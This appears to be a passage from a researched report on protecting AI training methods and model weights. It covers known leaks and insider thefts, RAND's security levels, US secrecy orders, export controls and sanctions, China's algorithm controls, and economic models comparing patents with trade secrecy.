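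LLaMA and miqu both leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders. A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers avoids that risk, but the weights can still be stolen in a break-in, as NovelAI's were. All three leaks were easy to notice because someone put the files online, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do.

### Self-driving cars and phone processors

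American companies working on self-driving cars reported thefts by employees several years before language model companies did. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, told the company in 2018 that he was leaving to join XPeng, a Chinese carmaker. Investigators found that he had copied confidential files, including a circuit board design, and arrested him at San Jose airport before a flight to China. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison. Prosecutors did not charge XPeng, which denied any involvement.

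Another former Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, flew to China the night after agents searched his home in 2018. In 2023, prosecutors announced charges accusing him of stealing source code for Apple's self-driving system while he had a job lined up with a Chinese company's American subsidiary. An American court cannot try him unless he returns or another country hands him over.

In 2019, Tesla filed a civil lawsuit accusing Guangzhi Cao of copying the source code of its Autopilot driving software before he moved to XPeng. Cao admitted uploading Tesla's code to his personal iCloud account but denied stealing it or giving it to XPeng. He settled with Tesla in 2021 and paid an undisclosed sum.

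In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with trade secret theft and obstruction of justice. They alleged that the engineers stole files from Google and other technology companies and transferred some of the material to Iran. After Google cut off one engineer's access, they said, the group photographed computer screens, which gets around software that monitors downloads. The files concerned the security of phone processors and cryptography, not AI algorithms, but a thief could use the same method to steal AI secrets.

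### The cases compared

| Asset | Route | Alleged beneficiary | Stage of proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chip and data-centre documents | Employee (Ding) | Two Chinese start-ups; prosecutors also alleged the Chinese government | Jury verdict upheld for theft; acquittal on espionage | Almost a year in prison; appeal under way |
| Conversations and files at OpenAI | Employee with a hidden recorder (Alfozan) | Not established; prosecutors cite Saudi contacts | Charge of intercepting conversations | Released on bond in November 2026; prosecutors want him back in custody |
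| OpenAI's internal messages | Break-in | Unknown; OpenAI suspected a private individual | Press report | OpenAI told staff but not the public |
| NovelAI's image model and code | Break-in | Anyone who downloaded them | Company confirmed the breach | Files stayed in circulation |
| Meta's LLaMA weights | Leak after release to researchers | Anyone who downloaded them | Files publicly available | Takedown requests; next version released openly |
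| An old Mistral model | Customer's employee | Anyone who downloaded it | Company confirmed the leak | Mistral asked for credit |
| Apple's car circuit design | Employee (Zhang) | XPeng, his next employer, which denied involvement | Guilty plea | 120 days in prison |
| Apple's self-driving code | Employee (Wang) | A Chinese company | Charge | Suspect left for China |
| Tesla's Autopilot code | Employee (Cao) | XPeng, according to Tesla's concerns | Civil lawsuit; copying admitted, theft denied | Settlement |
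| Google's phone processor files | Three engineers | Files allegedly sent to Iran | Charge | Charges announced in February 2026 |

Employees appear in more of these cases than outside hackers do, perhaps partly because they are easier to identify. Agents can search an employee's work laptop and home, whereas a foreign intruder may leave only a false trail. The table also leaves out distillation.

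Ding and Zhang are the only people in the table with criminal convictions, and both took designs for hardware or the systems around it. No court has yet convicted anyone of stealing a leading language model's training method for a foreign rival. Such a case would be harder to prosecute, because a method is more difficult to identify as a secret than a file is.

### Why a theft of weights could stay hidden

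Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. It has to notice the transfer or find traces of the intruder in its records, and skilled intruders can avoid detection either way. Google reported in September 2025 that hackers it linked to China had stayed in the networks of American law firms, software suppliers and technology companies for an average of 393 days before anyone found them. Some victims no longer had records old enough to show how the hackers had got in.

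If a thief runs a stolen model only on its own computers, the developer has nothing to examine. An intelligence service could use the model for years to write software or analyse documents. A company that sold access to it would be more likely to be caught, because the model's answers might resemble the original's, as users noticed with miqu. The company could reduce that risk by training the model further, or by using it only to produce training examples for another model. Outsiders would then have trouble telling theft from distillation.

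A developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, and a government may want silence while it investigates. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers requires them to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for developers covers thefts of weights more broadly, but developers send their reports to the AI Office, not the public.

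A simple calculation shows how little the lack of known cases proves. Suppose the public eventually learns of one theft in five. If foreign states had stolen leading weights three times, the chance that none of the thefts had become public would be

0.8³ ≈ 51%

If each such theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that ten would all stay secret would be about 11%. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, but on that assumption, the absence of public cases is fair evidence against frequent thefts and very weak evidence against one or two. That absence is also not a sign that thefts have happened. Chinese developers' progress has explanations other than theft, including their own research and distillation.

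### RAND's five security levels

RAND offered a way to measure protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into a supplier. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources for one attack |
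|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states' cyber forces | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

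The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 should also stop amateurs and professional hackers. Ding's method would have tested level 3, because he used access that Google had given him. A state could easily justify spending the $10 million budget at level 4 to steal a leading model, since the training run in the earlier example cost $300 million.

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and hire experts to attempt thefts. Higher security levels also require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. The researchers judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would take years of research and help from national security agencies to reach.

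These measures protect algorithmic secrets less well, because researchers cannot develop a training method without knowing and discussing it. A company could therefore reach level 4 for its weights while one dishonest employee could still steal its best ideas.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard with more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of ten megabits a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 18 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic said the standard should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. This level of protection is close to RAND's level 3.

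Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommended level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, and Google DeepMind does not state in the framework which level Google's systems have reached.

OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. It moved some of its technology onto isolated computers, introduced fingerprint checks for certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. During work on o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. None of the three companies claimed in these statements that it could stop a leading state's highest-priority operation.

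## What can governments add to the developer's choice?

Governments can restrict what a developer does with its own advance, or punish foreigners who take it. The US government mainly uses four instruments:

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it forbids | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A patent application whose publication could harm national security | Disclosing the invention; the patent office also withholds the patent | Does not apply if nobody seeks a patent |
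| Export control | Sending controlled technology abroad, or sharing it with foreign staff at home | Transfer without a licence | Does not cover published information |
| Sanctions | Significant theft of American trade secrets by foreigners | Most dealings with American companies and banks | Come after the theft |
| Informal request | Officials' concern about a line of research | Nothing, legally | The developer can refuse |

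### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies inspect patent applications while they are still confidential. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2026). The office then does not publish the application, grant the patent or forward any international application. The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Breaking an order can bring up to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

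An order forbids disclosure but still allows use, so the developer with the threefold saving could probably keep training models with its method. It would have no patent to enforce against rivals, but it could ask the government for compensation.

Such orders are rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts them at about 50 out of 600,000 applications a year. The number varies by year, and the Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 132 new orders in fiscal 2017. The government renews most old orders, so the total in force has grown from 5,784 that year to the 6,543 that the video *Your patent sucks* gives for fiscal 2025.

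Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support. A private AI developer would be more likely to receive a "John Doe" order, which covers inventions in which the government has no property interest. The government issued 39 of these in fiscal 2017 and 18 in fiscal 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether any orders concern AI.

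A developer that keeps its method as a trade secret never enters this system. An order can come too late, because researchers often publish soon after filing, as Google's did with the Transformer. An American order also cannot stop a laboratory in China from finding the same method.

The best evidence of the harm secrecy orders do comes from the Second World War. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,200 patent applications that the US government had ordered inventors to keep secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could compare heavily affected fields with others during and after the war.

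Gross found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view. But companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and slowed later work that built on them. The government still soon returned to the practice, and nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951, according to the *Invention Secrecy Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

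Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped filing for patents, so a fall in patenting does not necessarily mean a fall in research. AI developers could easily do the same today, since they already keep many of their best methods secret. Frequent secrecy orders would therefore give them another reason to avoid patents, and officials would see fewer of the methods they wanted to control.

### Export controls on model weights

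The Commerce Department requires a licence to export certain technologies. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the list. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, the new control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also applied the control to some weights produced outside the United States. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

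Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule's main provisions, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that the rule "has never been enforced."

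The replacement restricts chips instead of weights. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will divert the chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

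Chip restrictions limit what a rival can do with a method, though they do not stop the rival from learning it. A laboratory that stole the method behind the threefold saving would still need $100 million worth of computing for each training run. But the restrictions also make the theft more attractive to a laboratory short of chips.

The weights rule would have had limited effect even if it had survived. It required exporters to get a licence, which would not have stopped thieves. It also would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they fell below its compute threshold. A fixed threshold becomes less useful each year as better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability.

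### Foreign staff and the June 2026 letter

American export law also applies inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco has exported it to that engineer's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Ordinary AI training methods are not tightly controlled, so laboratories have usually been able to share them with foreign staff without a licence.

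In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the rule to require a licence before the company provided its Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The letter expressly included deemed exports, according to Bloomberg (2026), so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick said the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

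Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA was among the organisations that lost access to Mythos. The agency's red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses, had used the model through an Anthropic programme for security researchers, according to Defense One (2026).

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

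Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Mayer Brown describes two main legal doubts. First, the government had previously tried to control a model's weights but never access to the model. Second, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

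The letter concerned the use of finished models, but one of the regulations it relied on applies to any item under export control, which can include an unpublished training method. A similar letter about a method could force a laboratory to exclude foreign researchers from its own project. Companies would also need to track people's nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig already advised developers and their customers to consider nationality checks.

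### Publishing as a way out

American export rules do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain. A company might need a licence to email an unpublished method to a foreign laboratory, yet it could lawfully post the same method online for anyone to read. Export controls therefore work only while the developer wants to keep the method secret.

The exemption exists largely because of free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals panel in California ruled in 1999 that source code was expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source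 code.

A training method explained in a paper has a stronger claim to protection as speech than code does. Model weights have a weaker claim because people cannot read them as an explanation. No American court has settled whether the government may stop a developer from publishing weights.

### Sanctions on foreign companies

Sanctions can reach foreign companies that ignore American courts, because the government can impose them without a court judgment. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report at least once a year on foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, benefited from or supported significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect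 America's Intellectual Property* (2023).

The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. It sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two companies tied to him that allegedly traded in secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

On 19 October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. According to the summary of a report by VOA (2026), the government's broadcaster, they are Ding's company Zhisuan, the investor MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a partnership owned by one of the funds. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese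 firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The entries reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) show what the government blocked for the three MiraclePlus funds and partnerships:

- Property under American jurisdiction is frozen, and Americans may not do business with the entity except to import goods.
- American banks may not lend the entity more than $10 million in any 12 months.
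- The entity may not take part in currency trades or bank transfers under American jurisdiction.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

VOA described the list as "non-blocking", which is true of the list in general but not of these entries.

The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan. An investor may want American partners, dollar payments and stakes in companies that sell abroad, while a small Chinese start-up can do without them. Punishing an investor also gives other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But sanctions cannot recover Google's documents or prevent anyone in China from using them. The sanctions also came almost three years after Google first noticed one of Ding's uploads.

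China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response. It said China's achievements in AI came from its own research and open cooperation and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

Rice (2023) warned in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* that the act gives sanctioned companies little opportunity to contest a decision, which raises concerns about due process. Ding's case illustrates the difference between the standards for sanctions and for criminal conviction, because his acquittal on the espionage charges, which the Justice Department is appealing, did not prevent the sanctions.

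### China's controls on its own algorithms

China restricts the export of algorithms too. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump moved to force a sale of TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, then needed the government's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

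That gave China a say in a sale the United States was trying to impose. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American operations to a new company whose largest investors include the American software company Oracle. ByteDance licensed the recommendation algorithm instead of selling it, and the new company agreed to retrain it on American users' data. ByteDance therefore kept ownership of the method and the right to use it elsewhere.

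China's control worked partly because a sale of this size is public and needs lawyers, contracts and government approval. Officials would have had no similar way to stop an engineer from explaining the general approach to a new employer.

Beijing has reportedly tried to limit that risk as well. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. It said officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage over China. Other reports said DeepSeek had held some employees' passports. China has not published a general rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover or how strictly officials enforce them.

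### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

A dispute in December 2026 shows what happens when officials want a discovery kept secret but do not simply order it. The discovery concerned weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, not a method of building AI. Unreleased AI models found the weaknesses, and the models' developers had to decide how much to reveal.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are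 designed to withstand quantum computers.

The government had already issued a warning on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

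*The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The joint statement did not mention a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

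Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure because defenders may need time to fix their systems. But she argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, a rival may find the same weakness first. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

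History supports her point about borders. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method, now known as RSA, in 1977 and published it. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of about four years, but the MIT researchers got the credit and MIT got the American patent.

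The companies' warning may also help rivals slightly. Foreign researchers now know that AI can find serious weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and that they need not look in the post-quantum standards. The joint statement does not name a vulnerable algorithm, so they still have a lot to search through. Saying nothing would have revealed less, but organisations would have had less reason to change their encryption quickly.

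Temporary secrecy makes more sense here than for the threefold saving. Once warned, defenders can replace their encryption, and the secret becomes less dangerous as they do. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. No similar fix would make a better training method safe to release, so officials would have no clear point at which to lift the restriction.

### The costs for research, hiring and free speech

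State secrecy makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work or find each other's mistakes. It can even divide staff within a company, if only those with clearance may discuss a project. In return, a government can offer help such as classified warnings about foreign spies.

Restrictions on foreign staff would especially hurt American AI laboratories. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. Many have become permanent residents or citizens, so deemed export rules would not affect them. The others might need licences to do their jobs, and a laboratory could find it simpler not to hire them.

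Excluding a scientist can also send knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of communist sympathies, and five years later it let him leave for China. There he led the development of Chinese missiles.

Free speech protections limit the American government's power to keep an algorithm secret without the developer's agreement. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had used unclassified sources. The government abandoned the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Its case had been unusually strong, because federal law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment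 someone thinks of them. No such law covers AI algorithms, so the government would have a weaker case for stopping a researcher from publishing a training method.

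## When does secrecy beat a patent, and when does it not?

In surveys since the 1980s, American companies have generally rated patents below secrecy and lead time as ways to protect new production methods. Whether an AI developer should also prefer secrecy depends mainly on how fast its secret would leak and how well a patent would work against a particular rival.

### What companies report

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 manufacturing industries to rate methods of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories in 1994, asking them to estimate the share of their innovations that each method had effectively protected. Both teams asked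 separately about new products and new production processes.

| Method | Products, 1983 rating | Processes, 1983 rating | Products protected, 1994 | Processes protected, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because companies often combine methods.

A company has to show its products to customers, but it can hide the process it uses to make them. A training method is such a process, because customers get the model and never see how the developer made it.

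Patents worked best for drugs, where executives rated product patents 6.5 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 3.4 for computers. Levin and colleagues thought this was probably because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, while it is harder to tell whether parts of two complex systems do the same work in the same way. AI models are much more like computers than drugs in this respect.

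Patents slowed copying. In 53 of 129 industries, the typical executive thought that rivals would need more than three years to duplicate a major patented process, or could not do it in time to matter. For a major unpatented process, this was true in 23 industries. But for some kinds of innovation, executives in as many as 14 industries reported that a patent made copying cheaper or faster, and in many of those industries they also complained that patent documents revealed too much.

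When Cohen and colleagues asked the laboratories why they had not patented a recent invention, the most common reason was that rivals could legally invent around a patent, and 24% named disclosure as the most important reason. The laboratories still applied for patents on about half of their new products. Nearly all did so to prevent copying, but 82% also wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, and 59% wanted to avoid being sued. In industries such as electronics, where one product may use hundreds of patentable parts, companies often traded rights to each other's patents. An AI developer could therefore have good reason to patent a method even if it doubts it could catch infringers.

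Both surveys covered manufacturing and came long before language models. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015 that covered most of the economy. Companies again rated patents as less important than trade secrets. Information technology companies valued every kind of protection more than most other companies did, but ranked them in a broadly similar order. Information technology is a much wider category than AI, and all three studies concern commercial protection in general, not protection against foreign intelligence services.

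### Why the law lets rivals rediscover a secret

Some judges and lawyers have assumed that no rational inventor would choose secrecy for something patentable, since a patent gives stronger rights. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Algunos Principios Económicos sobre el Derecho del Secreto comercial*, a Spanish translation of their article on the economics of trade secret law, disagree. They describe three situations in which secrecy makes sense:

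- The invention has modest value. A patent has large fixed costs, while the cost of guarding a secret depends on how much others want it.
- The inventor expects rivals to need longer than a patent's whole term to find the invention.
- The invention does not qualify for a patent, but rivals will still need some time to find it. If everyone agrees that they will need five years, a full-length patent would reward the inventor far too much, and the law offers no five-year patent.

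The mismatch in the last example is extreme for a typical AI improvement, which the field may overtake within a year, while a patent lasts 20 years. A developer who keeps a method secret benefits only until others find it, so the length of the benefit roughly matches how hard the method was to discover.

That argument also helps explain why trade secret law permits independent discovery. If the law forbade it, an inventor would get something like a permanent patent without publishing anything. Patents can also encourage a wasteful race, because an inventor who wins by a single day gets the whole reward.

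Reverse engineering is harder to justify, because the person doing it knows whose secret they are after. But Friedman and colleagues point out that every company uses other companies' information as well as producing its own. Companies in the same industry might agree in advance to let each other study their products, because doing so often leads to improvements. A court would also struggle to tell whether a rival had found a method by reverse engineering or by its own research.

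Theft is different because it provokes expensive defences. In *E.I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a competitor of the chemical company du Pont hired a pilot to photograph a plant that du Pont was building. The court found that this violated du Pont's rights even though the flight was not a trespass. Without such a rule, du Pont might have paid for a temporary roof and its competitor might have paid for more flights, with no benefit to anyone else. Companies might also divide work so that each employee knows less, as OpenAI did to some extent while working on o1.

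The mutual-benefit argument is weaker when information flows only one way, for example to a military laboratory that publishes nothing. It applies better to commercial laboratories in China, whose methods American developers have also used.

Friedman and colleagues' analysis also shows how lawful discovery can reduce the value of guarding against theft. Suppose a secret has a 30% chance of being stolen and an independent 10% chance of being discovered lawfully. Preventing all theft would cut the total chance of losing it from 37% to 10%. If the chance of lawful discovery were 60%, the same protection would cut the total only from 72% to 60%. A developer therefore gains more from protecting a detailed recipe that rivals are unlikely to rediscover than from protecting an idea that several teams are close to finding.

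### Why the largest advances may stay secret

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a company that finds a cheaper way to make a product and competes with one rival. The company knows how large its advance is, but the rival can only guess from what the company reveals. The company decides whether to patent and how much to disclose. The rival then decides whether to use the disclosed knowledge and risk paying damages.

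For example, suppose the old method costs $70 a unit and no customer will pay $100 or more. A rival that copies a patented method expects to pay damages worth 20% of its sales. Putting these numbers into Anton and Yao's formulas gives the following results:

| Company's new cost per unit | What the company does | Cost the rival could reach with the published knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Patents the method and explains it fully | $60, but the rival does not use it |
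| $40 | Patents the method and explains part of it | $49 |
| $20 | Does not patent and keeps most of the method secret | $54 |

The company can safely disclose a small advance, because the rival would pay more in expected damages than it would save by copying. With a medium advance, the rival copies what it can, and the expected damages act as a licence fee. With a very large advance, the company profits mainly from having much lower costs than its rival, so it would lose more by disclosing the advance and closing that gap than it could recover in court. In this example, the company starts to prefer secrecy once its cost falls below about $23.

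The company still reveals something about its largest advance, because a rival that knows its competitor has much lower costs will produce less. Anton and Yao suggest this may be one reason Ford let journalists write in detail about its moving assembly line between 1913 and 1915. One series of articles became a 440-page book, but the book did not explain everything needed to make the system work.

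The preference for secrecy holds only when legal protection is weak, as it often is for AI algorithms. The model also concerns the cost of each unit sold, so it applies better to a method that makes every answer cheaper than to one that cuts the one-time cost of training.

Some evidence also goes against the prediction. In *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, Mosel found that survey data from small European firms strongly supported the traditional view that companies patent their most important inventions. He divided inventions into only two sizes, so the result does not rule out a switch to secrecy for the very largest. In AI, Google patented and published the Transformer, while OpenAI has never published how it trained o1.

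### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result. It treats an advance as a source of profit that shrinks over time:

- v is the extra profit per year, at the start, from having the method when rivals do not. It is separate from the $200 million that the developer saves on a training run, which it keeps even if rivals learn the method.
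- r is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less today.
- d is the rate at which the advance loses value as the field improves.
- L is the rate at which the secret leaks, by any route, including independent discovery. At L = 1, it lasts a year on average. A leak ends the extra profit.
- q is the share of the remaining value that a patent preserves after publication. It depends on whether the owner can find infringement, whether a court upholds the patent and whether the owner can enforce it against the rival.

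The method stays confidential under either choice until the patent office publishes the application at 18 months, so the model compares only what happens after that.

The secret has a chance of e^(−1.5L) of surviving until publication. Adding up its expected discounted profits from then on gives

value of secrecy after 1.5 years = v × e^(−1.5(r + d + L)) / (r + d + L)

A leak no longer matters once the patent application is public, but the developer keeps only the share q:

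value of the patent after 1.5 years = q × v × e^(−1.5(r + d)) / (r + d)

The patent is worth more if

q > (r + d)/(r + d + L) × e^(−1.5L)

The table shows how large q must be when r = 0.1. With d = 1, an advance loses about 63% of its value each year, which is roughly right for an ordinary AI improvement. With d = 0.1, it loses about 10%.

| Leak rate L | Average time before a leak | q needed if d = 1 | q needed if d = 0.1 |
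|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

The faster a secret leaks, the less the developer gives up by patenting it. At L = 1, the method has only a 22% chance of still being secret when the application is published, so even a weak patent can be worth having. At L = 0.2, the chance is 74%, and the patent must preserve most of the remaining value to make up for what it reveals.

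For an ordinary improvement, the choice between a patent and secrecy affects only a small part of its total value. With d = 1, only 19% of the value of a method that never leaked would come after the first 18 months, compared with 74% with d = 0.1. Patents therefore make most sense for methods that last, such as the Transformer.

The size of the advance, v, cancels out of the comparison. Anton and Yao get a different result because the rival in their model learns from what the company publishes and changes its behaviour, an effect that is not included here.

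### The threefold saving against three rivals

The numbers below are guesses about a patent on the training method behind the threefold saving, including an even chance that a court would uphold the patent. Multiplying the three chances gives q.

| Rival | Chance of finding infringement | Chance the patent is upheld | Share that can be enforced | q | Assumed L | q needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
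| American laboratory | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Foreign company selling in the United States | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Foreign state using the method at home | near 0 | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The patent narrowly beats secrecy against the American laboratory, because engineers change jobs easily and an American court can order the laboratory to hand over its training records. If v is $100 million, the patent is worth $2.4 million after publication and secrecy is worth $2.0 million.

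Secrecy easily beats a patent as protection against the foreign company, because American patent law may not cover a model trained abroad by the patented method. The result could change if the developer patented a feature of the finished model and the foreign company ran its model on American servers. If the developer had a 70% chance of finding infringement and could enforce 70% of its rights, q would be about 0.25. Secrecy would still win at L = 0.5, but the patent would win comfortably at L = 1, and a feature that customers can see probably leaks at least as fast as L = 1.

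A patent never protects a method from the foreign state better than secrecy does, however fast the method leaks, because the state can use the published method without paying. The developer may lose little profit from this, since a military laboratory does not compete for its customers. The developer can therefore have reason to choose a patent when its government would prefer secrecy.

A published patent reveals the method to every rival. Suppose half of the developer's extra profit depends on keeping the American laboratory from using the method and half on keeping the foreign company from using it. The average q is then about 0.08, below the average of 0.22 needed for a patent to be the better choice. Secrecy is therefore better overall, even though a patent would be slightly better against the American laboratory alone.

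### When to publish

Publishing the method ends the extra profit but can bring outside improvements, easier hiring and influence over standards. B is the total value of these benefits.

Waiting to publish delays the benefits of publication and risks another team publishing first and taking the credit. If any leak destroys those benefits, waiting costs about (r + L) × B a year, where r is the annual discount rate, L is the annual chance of a leak, and B is the value of the benefits. The developer should keep the method secret as long as exclusive use earns more than that.

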